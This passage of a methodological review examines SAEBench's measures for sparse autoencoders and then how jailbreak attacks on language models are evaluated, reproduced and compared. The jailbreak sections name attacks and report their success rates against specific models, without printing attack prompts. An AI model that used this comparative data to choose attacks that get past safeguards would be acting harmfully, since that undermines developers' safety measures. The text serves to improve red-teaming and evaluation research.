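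The absorption measure looks for the "Lily" fault in a case where the right answer is known, the first letter of a word. For each letter, the software trains a probe on the model's raw activations and treats the probe's direction as the true one. It then uses sparse probing to find the main latent for that letter, and adds further latents if they clearly improve detection. On held-out words that the raw probe classifies correctly, it calculates how much of the letter's direction the main latents supply (M) and how much other latents supply (O). If the main latents supply less than the full amount in the model's activation, the word's absorption score is

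$$\frac{O}{O+M}.$$

With M = 3 and O = 1, for example, the score is 0.25. A word scores zero if the main latents supply the full amount. SAEBench averages the scores over all the words and plots one minus the result, so that higher is better, as with its other measures. This measure doesn't switch off any latents either. An earlier version did, but that works only in a model's early and middle layers, because by the later layers the model has already copied the spelling information to another token.

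Automated interpretation uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in place of a human reader. The model reads passages on which a latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description of what the latent responds to. It then reads 14 unmarked passages and uses the description to predict which of them activate the latent. The latent is active on four of the 14, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over many latents. Because random passages rarely activate a sparse latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 10 times in 14, or 71%. A score of 80% is only about nine points above that baseline. The test doesn't require training a probe, so it can cover latents for which nobody has labelled data.

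### Measures that switch latents off or change them

A latent can track a concept without containing all of it. Karvonen and colleagues introduced two measures that test for this by setting latents to zero. They reasoned that a concept's influence disappears completely only if the zeroed latents include every one that carries it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one of the suite's tasks, the training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses only. The classifier is supposed to learn the profession, but gender predicts the label equally well, so it picks up both. The software trains a separate probe to detect gender and uses it to rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to the gender signal. It switches off the top *n* and tests the biased classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.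 The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}},$$

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the change, A_abl its accuracy after it, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession.

As an invented example, suppose the biased classifier is right on 65% of the balanced set and the directly trained one on 95%, which leaves 30 points to gain. SAE P stores gender in a few latents that carry only gender. Switching off 20 latents raises accuracy to 86%, so P scores 21/30, or 0.70. SAE Q spreads gender over about 200 latents, so switching off 20 removes little of it. Accuracy rises only to 71%, and Q scores 0.20. In SAE R, the latents that carry gender also carry profession. Switching them off also removes useful information, so accuracy falls to 62% and R scores −0.10.

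This result depends on *n*. Switching off 200 latents would remove most of the gender signal from Q, and accuracy might reach 83%, for a score of 0.60. In P, the other 180 latents would have little to do with gender, and some would carry information about profession, so accuracy might drop back to 80%, for a score of 0.50. P is better when a person has to inspect the latents by hand, and Q when a program can remove any number of them.

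Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The software trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, and finds the latents that contribute most to each. It switches off the accountant latents and records the accuracy of every probe, then does the same for each other class. If A_j is the accuracy of probe *j* before any change, and A_{i,j} its accuracy with the latents for class *i* switched off, the score is

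$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j}).$$

Where a probe loses 20 points from its own latents and 4 points on average from those of other classes, the score is 0.16. (Karvonen and colleagues print the subtractions the other way round, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but their description makes the intended direction clear.)

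RAVEL, adapted from an existing benchmark, tests whether changing the latents changes what the language model writes. For example, the change might make the model treat Paris as a Japanese city while still stating that people there speak French. The software encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, replaces some of Paris's latent values with Tokyo's, and puts the decoded result back into the model. It trains a mask, a list of yes-or-no choices, to decide which latents to copy. The score averages the share of cases where the intended fact changes and the share where the other facts stay the same. For comparison, a method that could also learn its own directions scored 0.87.

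The unlearning measure tests how well a sparse autoencoder can be used to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its other abilities. Without using a probe, SAEBench finds latents that are often active on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to a negative value whenever they activate. It then measures the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology and unrelated subjects, using only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the options. It tries 16 combinations of settings, discards those that push accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to include more tests of this kind, but the model they used lacked the knowledge to pass the others even before it was modified.

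### The first comparison and the Matryoshka SAE

For the first comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score could not be due to differences in training data.

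Five of the designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-Annealing) were mostly attempts to improve the reconstruction curve. They generally beat the original ReLU design, which came last on loss recovered, but Karvonen and colleagues often struggled to tell the five apart on the suite's other measures. Either better reconstruction had little effect on the qualities these measures stand for, or the measures were too noisy to detect the effect.

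The seventh design, the Matryoshka SAE, did stand out. Bussmann and colleagues named it after the Russian nesting dolls because it contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. In their largest version, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and finally all 65,536. Apart from a standard auxiliary term, the training loss adds up the errors at all these sizes:

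$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents.

This makes absorption costly. Suppose the general latent for female names is among the first 2,048 and the Lily latent comes later. If the general latent is inactive on "Lily", the smallest dictionary has nothing to represent the name's femaleness with, and its error rises. The early latents therefore have to stay general, while the later ones can specialise. (The pressure applies only between one size and the next, so in principle a latent could still absorb another from the same block.)

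Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 known features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary SAE, the latent for a parent feature switched off whenever one of its children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE it stayed on, and the learned directions closely matched the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared it at an L0 of 40 with BatchTopK, which uses the same rule for choosing active latents. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations and BatchTopK 72%. Absorption was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK needed three latents on average to represent a first letter, and Matryoshka needed one.

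Karvonen and colleagues report a similar pattern across the suite. At an L0 between 40 and 200, the widest Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing, although the project's web page calls them only near best on sparse probing. They beat other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. As the dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs got worse at SCR and absorption, while Matryoshka SAEs improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption.

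### The case for several metrics

This result is SAEBench's best argument for reporting many scores. Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs on the reconstruction curve at an L0 below 100. A leaderboard based on that curve alone would have ranked it below four designs that it clearly beat on disentanglement, the separation of different concepts into different latents. A researcher who used that leaderboard to decide what to develop further would probably have dropped Matryoshka.

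The suite also reduced the work behind the Matryoshka paper and made it easier to trust. Bussmann and colleagues took the six competing designs from SAEBench's published collection and trained their own SAEs on the same data in the same order. They did not have to rebuild each competitor, which takes time and gives researchers many chances to weaken it by accident. A full evaluation takes just under two hours per SAE on a consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup.

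Matryoshka had close ties to SAEBench, however. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, and the first public account of Matryoshka's design appeared nine days after the suite's beta release. Its inventors also chose fixed dictionary sizes over random ones partly because the fixed sizes scored slightly better on the evaluations, and the absorption measure tests for the fault they had set out to remove. This probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 0.05 against 0.49, and the artificial data provide separate evidence that the method works as intended. The suite's remaining support for Matryoshka is more uneven because it includes SCR and TPP, the two measures that Chanin later advised researchers to abandon. Without them, Matryoshka would still lead on absorption and RAVEL.

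Reporting many metrics also makes it harder to reject a poor design. The ReLU SAE, which did worst on loss recovered, had the best scores on one-latent sparse probing once L0 exceeded 200. With eight measures and a wide range of sparsities, the inventor of almost any SAE can probably find some setting where it scores best. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and users want different things from an SAE. That is reasonable, but it leaves each reader to decide whether better disentanglement is worth a loss of two percentage points in explained variance. They also concede that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the suite's tasks, so even the top-scoring SAE may not be the best tool.

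SAEBench's eight measures do not test some important qualities, including whether separate training runs produce the same useful latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts that the Matryoshka design does well on these measures, but points out that nothing in its training guarantees this consistency. An SAE could score well on all eight even if a second run produced a rather different dictionary.

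### Default settings that can change a ranking

SAEBench provides a file of default settings for every measure, and the main ones are in this table.

| Measure | Default data | Latents used |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 3,200 passages of web text | All |
| Sparse probing | 35 tasks from five datasets | 1, 2 or 5 |
| Absorption | English words and word pieces from the model's vocabulary | Main latents for each letter, compared with all others |
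| Automated interpretation | 2 million tokens of general text | 1,000, chosen at random |
| SCR | Eight pairs of professions or product types, from two datasets | 5 to 500 switched off; the main results use 20 |
| TPP | Ten professions or product types, from the same two datasets | 5 to 500 switched off; the main results use 20 |
| RAVEL | Cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each | However many the mask selects |
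| Unlearning | Biology questions and four unrelated subjects | 10 or 20 forced to a negative value |

The number of latents switched off matters in real evaluations as well as in the invented example. Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 because a person could inspect that many by hand. They found that the designs kept roughly the same relative positions from 5 to 50 but not at 500. Chanin treats 10 as standard, and his figures for two published SAEs show how width comparisons can depend on the number switched off. With 10 latents off, the SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.287 on SCR and the one with 65,000 scored 0.174. With 500 off, they scored 0.302 and 0.351, so the order reversed, though this second gap was below his threshold for a reliable difference between two single runs.

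Sparsity can also change how the designs rank, and no default setting can determine which level is right. Matryoshka often lost its lead at an L0 above 200. TPP gave higher scores at L0 values above 400, while SCR, a closely related measure, did not. The suite's documentation, *SAE Bench*, therefore advises researchers to train a new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines.

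The main result also depends on which SAEs the team compared. Matryoshka's advantage was largest at 65,000 latents and sometimes disappeared at smaller widths. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. Their explanation is plausible, but relying on Gemma-2-2B limits the main comparison of designs to one layer of one model.

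Although the SAEs were trained on equal amounts of data, a Matryoshka SAE with five nested sizes takes about 50% longer to train than an ordinary one. Extra training would probably not have helped the other SAEs much, because many scores were already close to their final level after 50 million of the 500 million tokens, and absorption tends to get worse as training continues.

Changes between versions of the suite can matter as much as the settings. In the beta release, another latent counted as absorbing a letter only if it supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The full release dropped that minimum, so absorption scores from the two are not comparable. The team now keeps a frozen copy of the software for reproducing the paper's results, while the main version continues to change.

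The ranking of the ReLU design changed for a different reason. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs suffered less from absorption than newer designs, and they blamed the field's pursuit of better reconstruction for making the problem worse. They then retrained the ReLU SAEs with an improved method, and the new versions had the highest absorption of all. The team believe absorption had looked low in the earlier SAEs because they contained many dead latents, which never activate. The December ranking therefore reflected a flaw in how one group had trained its ReLU SAEs rather than a property of the design.

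## Surveys of practice: whether papers use common measures

Shared suites can make papers comparable only if researchers use them without changing the settings. For jailbreaks, the evidence on whether they do comes from two surveys of published papers and a table in a third paper that lists the judge used for each of 30 attacks. For sparse autoencoders, the evidence comes from a few individual papers.

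### Test sets and judges in jailbreak papers

Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024, most of them too early to have been influenced by the suites. They sorted the judges into four families: human annotators, lists of refusal phrases, chat models with written instructions, and text classifiers. Chat models were the most common, followed by phrase lists (23.1% of uses) and human annotators. Papers differed even within a family, because each study that matched phrases used its own list. The toolkit they built from these judges contains five versions of the GCG paper's list alone. They concluded that the field had no consensus on how to evaluate a jailbreak.

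*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak methods from 2022 onwards, choosing papers that were highly cited or had appeared at leading security and AI conferences. It reports that most of this work still used AdvBench and scored responses by checking for refusal phrases. The paper's table supports the claim about AdvBench better than the claim about refusal phrases. At least 23 of the 37 methods used AdvBench, but fewer than half (about 16) used refusal phrases. About as many had a GPT model label the responses, and around ten used a fine-tuned model. The methods that used AdvBench were not all tested on the same set of requests, since nine of them ran only 50, 64 or 100 of its 520.

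Few of the papers used the suites released in 2024. Three methods used behaviours from HarmBench or JailbreakBench, and one used StrongREJECT's prompts. Only AutoDAN-Turbo, from October 2024, used a test set and judge from the same suite. This is weak evidence that researchers rejected the suites, because many of the papers came out before the suites existed.

Huang and colleagues suspect that researchers copy the old set-up so they can compare their results with those of earlier papers. If so, the wish for comparability discourages researchers from adopting better tests, because the first group to switch has to re-run its baselines or go without them. Huang and colleagues therefore advise anyone who proposes a new benchmark to publish results on it for many existing attacks.

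AdvBench scored by refusal phrases was already a common measure of a sort, used by 13 of the surveyed methods. It was a poor one, as Mazeika and colleagues had shown when they tested both the dataset and the scoring method. A count of adopters can show that a field has settled on a measure, but not that readers learned more from the papers that used it. If all 37 papers had used this measure, readers could easily have ranked the attacks, but the rankings would often have been wrong.

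### GuidedBench's guidelines

Huang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement between judges on missing criteria. A typical judge gets the same general instructions for every question, so it has to decide what a successful answer to each one would contain. They propose a separate guideline for each question.

They first reviewed about 18,000 responses to questions from six existing test sets and found four recurring faults in the questions. Models did not refuse some of them in the first place. Others were set in an artificial scenario, had answers equally useful for innocent purposes, or were too vague to have a definite answer. The team kept 200 questions from a pool of 1,823 and rewrote most of the 200. All the target models refuse the 180 core questions, while the other 20 cover topics, such as financial advice, that only some developers restrict.

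Each guideline lists what an answer would need in order to help an attacker. Some of its points are entities, the specific things the answer must name, and others are actions, the steps it must explain. There are at most three of each, and 4.3 points in total on average. The team's harmless parallel is a cake recipe, where the ingredients would be the entities and the baking steps the actions. A judge model reads the question, the response and the list, and answers yes or no for every point. If the guideline for question *i* has gᵢ points and the judge finds mᵢ of them, then

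$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{g_i}.$$

Six model safety specialists reviewed the guidelines. All points count equally because the team found weighting them by severity too subjective. A response can therefore earn credit for parts that are useless without the part it leaves out. To check the judge models, two experts labelled 700 responses. They agreed with each other on 93.4%, and DeepSeek-V3, the judge used for the reported scores, agreed with one expert on 97.1% and the other on 94.9%.

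The team then ran ten attacks on five target models from 2023 and 2024. Some of the attacks had earlier claimed success rates above 90%, and the best of them averaged about 30% on GuidedBench. Those two figures are not like for like. The 30% is a mean share of scoring points, so it could come from complete answers to 30% of the questions or from a fragment of an answer to every one. A fairer comparison puts the same attacks through several scoring systems. These are the averages, in per cent, over topics and target models:

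| Attack | GuidedBench | StrongREJECT | PAIR's judge | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 30.1 | 73.1 | 30.3 | 68.0 |
| SCAV | 27.6 | 88.2 | 52.9 | 80.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 20.0 | 35.9 | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| PAIR | 14.6 | 57.2 | 15.3 | 29.9 |
| DRA | 13.2 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 47.1 |
| GCG | 10.8 | 26.3 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepInception | 10.2 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 24.1 |
| TAP | 8.4 | 36.5 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| MultiJail | 4.8 | 21.3 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
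| FSJ | 0.8 | 10.7 | 21.0 | 36.3 |

The column headings make the suites look more like shared standards than they are. Huang and colleagues ran all four systems with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so the HarmBench column uses that suite's instructions but not its fine-tuned model. They also say StrongREJECT's ratings run from 0 to 5, but the original ratings run from 1 to 5 before rescaling, so that column may not be on the original scale.

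GuidedBench gives the lowest score in every row. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to responses that look harmful but leave out what an attacker would need. Responses that only reworded the question passed 63.6% of the time under HarmBench's instructions and 5.2% of the time under GuidedBench's. Huang and colleagues call the rankings from the language-model judges broadly consistent, unlike phrase matching, which almost reversed the order of the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. But the judges' rankings still differ in places. GPTFuzzer ranks first among those attacks under GuidedBench and HarmBench but near the bottom under StrongREJECT, and AutoDAN ranks above SCAV only under GuidedBench.

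Some of GuidedBench's own ranking is also uncertain. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for an attack's score is about six percentage points wide on average. The team consider this precise enough because gaps between methods typically exceed ten points, but no two attacks ranked next to each other in their main results are more than ten points apart. The attacks' average scores also cover different sets of models, because AutoDAN and three other attacks need access to a model's internals and the team ran them only on two small Llama models.

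Huang and colleagues claim in the abstract of their GuidedBench paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, that it reduces variance between evaluators by at least 76.03%. They had three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-v1.5-pro) score each response and calculated how much the scores varied. The average variance was 0.0077 for GuidedBench and between 0.043 and 0.045 for the three rival systems, a reduction of 82–83%. The 76.03% figure comes from a comparison with just one component of StrongREJECT, its rating of how specific a response is. Compared with its other rating, of how convincing a response is, the reduction is 72.6%, so "at least" is not quite right. However, the comparison with the rivals' full scores matters most, and the abstract's figure understates that reduction.

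Part of the reduction comes from averaging. Two judges who disagree about a single yes-or-no verdict differ by 1, but if they disagree about one scoring point out of four, they differ by only 0.25. If judges disagreed about each scoring point as often as about a whole response, and those disagreements were independent, averaging over 4.3 points would cut the variance by about 77% (1 − 1/4.3). Disagreements about the same response are probably related, so the real effect should be smaller. The paper also reports 94% agreement among the three models, which is more direct evidence that guidelines help. A score that depends less on the choice of judge is useful when papers use different judges.

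### Which judges newer papers use

Papers do still use different judges. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, re-ran 30 attacks from papers first posted between October 2023 and December 2025, and their results table names the judge in each original evaluation. Counting the entries gives seven kinds:

| Judge | 2023–2024 | 2025 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
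| GPT-4o | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| People | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The choice of judge varied more in 2025 than in earlier years. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the most common judge, but it scored only seven of that year's 18 attacks. These counts probably understate the differences, because two papers that both used GPT-4 may have given it different instructions. The 30 entries represent 26 papers, since four papers contributed two attacks each.

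The table lists at most two of the 30 attacks with a suite's own judge. JailbreakBench's judge is Llama-3-70B and HarmBench's is a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, but the table does not show whether the papers also used the suites' instructions or fine-tuning. Only one of the seven attacks tested on JailbreakBench's behaviours used Llama-3-70B as the judge. Researchers often seem to use a suite's list of behaviours but not its judge. However, the table gives only one setting per paper, so some papers may have reported results from the official judge as well.

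The same table cannot show how often researchers use each test set, because Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and gave priority to AdvBench. A paper that followed HarmBench throughout could not qualify, which probably lowers the count for HarmBench's judge too.

Papers from 2026 also mix parts from different suites. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) combines AdvBench with 300 of HarmBench's 510 behaviours and two further test sets, and applies six attacks, chosen for the study, to all of them. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and StrongREJECT's written criteria, but they used Qwen3-30B as the judge and a cut-off of 0.5 to turn the graded score into success or failure. They note that the original accuracy checks on StrongREJECT do not show that this version is accurate.

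Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, names six judges that recur in recent work, including those of HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Mu adds that studies commonly validate their chosen judges separately, on different data, which repeats work without making the results comparable. All these counts and examples come from research papers, so they don't show which suites developers use to test their own models.

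### The multiplication of suites

The number of attempts to unify jailbreak evaluation has grown. *EasyJailbreak* (2024) offered a "unified framework" within weeks of HarmBench, on the grounds that attacks were hard to compare when papers used different data and target models. JailbreakEval followed in June. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticised five earlier efforts as unbalanced or incomplete and introduced their own. *OpenRT* (2026) extends unified evaluation to models that also take images. The table lists these with the suites already described.

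| Suite or toolkit | Date | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT | February–April 2024 | Three test sets, each with its own scoring |
| *EasyJailbreak* | March 2024 | Software for 11 attacks, run on 10 models |
| JailbreakEval | June 2024 | 20 existing judges and a vote among five of them |
| GuidedBench | February 2025 | 200 questions, each with a guideline |
| TeleAI-Safety | December 2025 | 342 prompts, 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges |
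| *OpenRT* | January 2026 | Software with interchangeable attacks, test sets and judges |
| Jailbreak Foundry | 2026 | 30 attacks under one harness, with AdvBench and a GPT-4o judge |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | October 2026 | A procedure that compares a model's safety with and without attack |

The list is incomplete. Chen and colleagues also compare their work with JailJudge, AISafetyLab and PandaGuard, and Huang and colleagues mention JailTrickBench and a Chinese suite called JailBench.

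Several of these projects reuse earlier ones, so a long list does not prove that the field is fragmenting. GuidedBench draws its questions from six older sets, including those of all three 2024 suites. In JailbreakEval, Ran and colleagues argue that no automated judge fits every context, so instead of choosing one, they put the existing judges behind a single interface where researchers can run several on the same responses. This helps comparison if researchers report results from more than one judge.

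But software with interchangeable parts standardises the code without settling how to measure success. Two groups can both use TeleAI-Safety, choose different judges from its 19, and publish success rates that are no more comparable than before. Fang and colleagues cite EasyJailbreak, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT as improvements in reproducibility, but still find that settings vary substantially between papers. Part of their explanation is that someone has to add each new attack to a framework by hand, so the collections fall behind the literature and the next team has a reason to build a new one.

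Academic incentives are probably one reason teams build new suites instead of adopting existing ones. A team that adopted HarmBench and reported its results would have had less to publish. Chen and colleagues compare six projects on five features, and only JailJudge and their own project have all five. One of the features is whether a project includes methods its team invented, which does not make results more comparable. They also mark HarmBench as lacking both defences and methods of its own, although HarmBench's paper introduced the R2D2 defence.

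### Adoption of SAEBench

SAE research shows some of the same habits, though a few examples cannot establish how common they are. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on two of SAEBench's eight measures, RAVEL and the 113-task version of sparse probing. It gives means and standard deviations over five training runs, which is more than many papers report. However, its authors trained the SAEs on rescaled activations and on a tenth as many tokens as Karvonen and colleagues used. Readers therefore cannot safely compare its scores with those of the original suite, though they can compare the SAEs within the paper.

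Other researchers use SAEBench's collection of trained SAEs more than its scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) applies a different evaluation framework to all 252 of them. *CE-Bench* (2025), a rival suite, starts with 36 SAEs of six designs and uses SAEBench's results as the ground truth for checking its own interpretability scores. It leaves out the Matryoshka design, SAEBench's strongest performer, for lack of reference annotations. Agreement between the two suites would therefore not show that CE-Bench would also rank that design highly.

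New evaluation methods have multiplied in SAE research too. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to tell SAE designs apart, and offer artificial data with known true features as a complement to them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SynthSAEBench to four designs but also recommends its own protocol, in which researchers train three deliberately restricted SAEs alongside any new design.

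These projects often share trained SAEs or test data, so a later team can apply a new measure to the same SAEs or data and see whether the old ranking holds. The shared SAEs could therefore remain useful even if researchers stop trusting some of the SAEBench scores. Such re-testing is harder with jailbreak papers that publish only a success rate.

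## Experiments that re-run published methods side by side

When a jailbreak paper publishes only a success rate, other researchers have to run the attack again to check it. Fang and colleagues re-ran 30 attacks, first using each paper's own settings to check the published rate, and then using one harness for all 30 to make the results comparable.

### Thirty attacks under their own settings

For each attack, Fang and colleagues picked one published result to reproduce, normally the one in the paper's main results table for the newest GPT model it covered. They matched the test set, target model, attack settings and judge where they could, and calculated

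$$\Delta=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{re-run}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{published}}.$$

On average, the re-runs scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers reported. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and the average is small mostly because they cancel out. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points. Eighteen of the 30 re-runs came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten.

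Chance alone would produce gaps of roughly this size in small tests. The published rates average 84%, and two independent runs of an attack with that true success rate, on 50 requests each, would differ by about six points on average. Runs on the same requests should differ somewhat less, as should runs on the larger sets that some of the papers used. Most of the published rates therefore seem to be repeatable.

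This is compatible with the failed reproduction that led to StrongREJECT, because Souly and colleagues read the responses and applied a stricter standard, while Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own definition of success. A lenient judge would pass the same empty responses in both runs, so a close match shows that the number is repeatable but doesn't show whether the responses were harmful.

The published attack success rates are still not comparable with each other, because the 30 original evaluations used 14 combinations of test set, target model and judge, and no combination covered more than seven attacks. In slides for ICML 2026, Fang and colleagues contrast QueryAttack's 82.2%, measured on AdvBench requests sent to GPT-4, with Past-Tense's 88.0%, measured on JailbreakBench behaviours sent to GPT-4o.

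### How far to trust the reproduction

When a re-run fell more than ten points short, Fang and colleagues revised their version of the attack, ran it again, and kept the revision unless it did worse. They did not do the same when a re-run scored more than ten points too high, so the procedure biased the results upward. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the second attempt narrowed the average gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the mean gap across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, from about −1.5, which is too small a change to overturn the main finding.

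Some re-runs also scored higher than the published results. The largest increase, 20 points for an attack called SATA-MLM, came partly from better handling of retries, according to Fang and colleagues. A re-run that retries more effectively is a slightly different test from the one in the paper, so its higher score may be weak evidence about the accuracy of the original.

Agreement with the published results also depended on whether the original team had released its code. For the 22 attacks with official code, Fang and colleagues' re-runs averaged 2.0 percentage points above the published success rates. For the eight they rebuilt from the paper alone, the re-runs averaged 4.5 points below. In a separate test on five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when they used only the paper and 86.3% when they also used the code, with one attack, GTA, gaining 48.6 points. The papers evidently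 left out details that affect the result, such as default settings and rules for retries. A reader who rebuilt one of these attacks from its paper might get a much lower rate and wrongly conclude that the original claim was false.

Some of the matches are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the original evaluations used human judges, whereas Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o. Their rates differed from the published ones by −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points, but changing the judge could hide a difference in the attack or make one appear. Half of the published rates were 90% or higher, so those re-runs could exceed them by at most 10 points. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly perfect score is a poor test of whether two versions of an attack are the same. They compared four of their versions with the original code by hand and found no important differences, though in the slides they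 describe such checks as targeted and not exhaustive.

The results table also contains small errors, though they do not change the conclusion. For three attacks, the printed difference does not match the two success rates beside it: QueryAttack (+1.2 printed, +1.8 from the rates), RTS-Attack (−2.2 and −4.2) and TrojFill (−6.3 and −9.5). Recalculating every difference from the success rates gives a mean of +0.26 and a mean absolute gap of 5.9, while the printed differences give +0.41 and 5.7. The two headline figures, +0.26 and 5.7, therefore appear to come from different versions of the data.

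### The same attacks under one harness

For the common comparison, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on AdvBench against ten target models, with GPT-4o as the only judge. The average success rate was 78.8% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% against GPT-4o, 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. (These were not the newest models by the time of the paper's July 2026 version.)

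Average success rates for the more resistant models don't show how widely results vary between attacks. Six attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded 94% of the time. Against GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks scored zero, but Mousetrap reached 82% and RTS-Attack 51.1%. Those two attacks account for almost half of that model's average.

The results depend heavily on the pairing of attack and model. JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded every time against Qwen3-14B and never against GPT-OSS-120B. Two accurate, fully reproducible papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about GPT-OSS-120B, with one reporting that it was perfectly safe because it tested only JAIL-CON-CIT and the other reporting that it was highly vulnerable because it tested only Mousetrap.

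Rankings of attack families also changed with the model. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that try many independent versions of a prompt with attacks that revise the prompt in response to the model's replies. Against GPT-5.1, the independent attacks averaged 50.9% and the revising attacks 26.8%. Against GPT-4, the independent attacks did worse, averaging 45.0% to the revising attacks' 71.5%. However, the independent family contains only five attacks, and two of them are variants from a single paper that scored 94% and 90% against GPT-5.1. Without those two, the family's average against GPT-5.1 drops to about 23.5%, below that of the revising attacks. The reversal may therefore reflect one paper's unusually effective attacks more than a general difference between the families.

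The attacks also used different amounts of computation, even in the common harness. Fang and colleagues kept the settings from each attack's own paper, including its number of tries, to reproduce the attacks faithfully. PAIR and GTA, for example, used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM. Comparisons of one attack across the ten models are therefore sounder than comparisons of different attacks on one model.

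### Two more re-runs and their rankings

Two other teams published large re-runs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, introduced the Security Cube framework and used it to test 13 attacks and five defences, mainly on HarmBench's behaviours. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences on JailbreakBench's behaviours with HarmBench's judge.

Security Cube shows the same dependence on the pairing of attack and model. An attack called LLM-Adaptive has an average success rate of 57.7% over ten models, but no single model is near that figure. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time against six of them and at most 5% of the time against the other four. Xu and colleagues therefore add a measure of how concentrated an attack's success is. If αᵢ is its success rate against model *i*, the measure is

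$$\frac{\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2+\dots+\alpha_N^2}{(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_N)^2}.$$

With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.10, and one that works on only a single model scores 1. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, close to the 0.17 an attack would score if it worked equally well on six models and never on the other four. ReNeLLM, which has the highest average at 66.6%, scores 0.12.

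Their measure of stability is less helpful. They generated ten prompts for each of 12 requests and reported the spread of the outcomes, taking a low spread to mean a reliable attack. Most of the printed values match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, √(p(1−p)), where *p* is the share that succeeded. By this formula, an attack that succeeds on two prompts out of ten gets the same 0.40 as one that succeeds on eight, and an attack that always fails gets 0, the best possible score.

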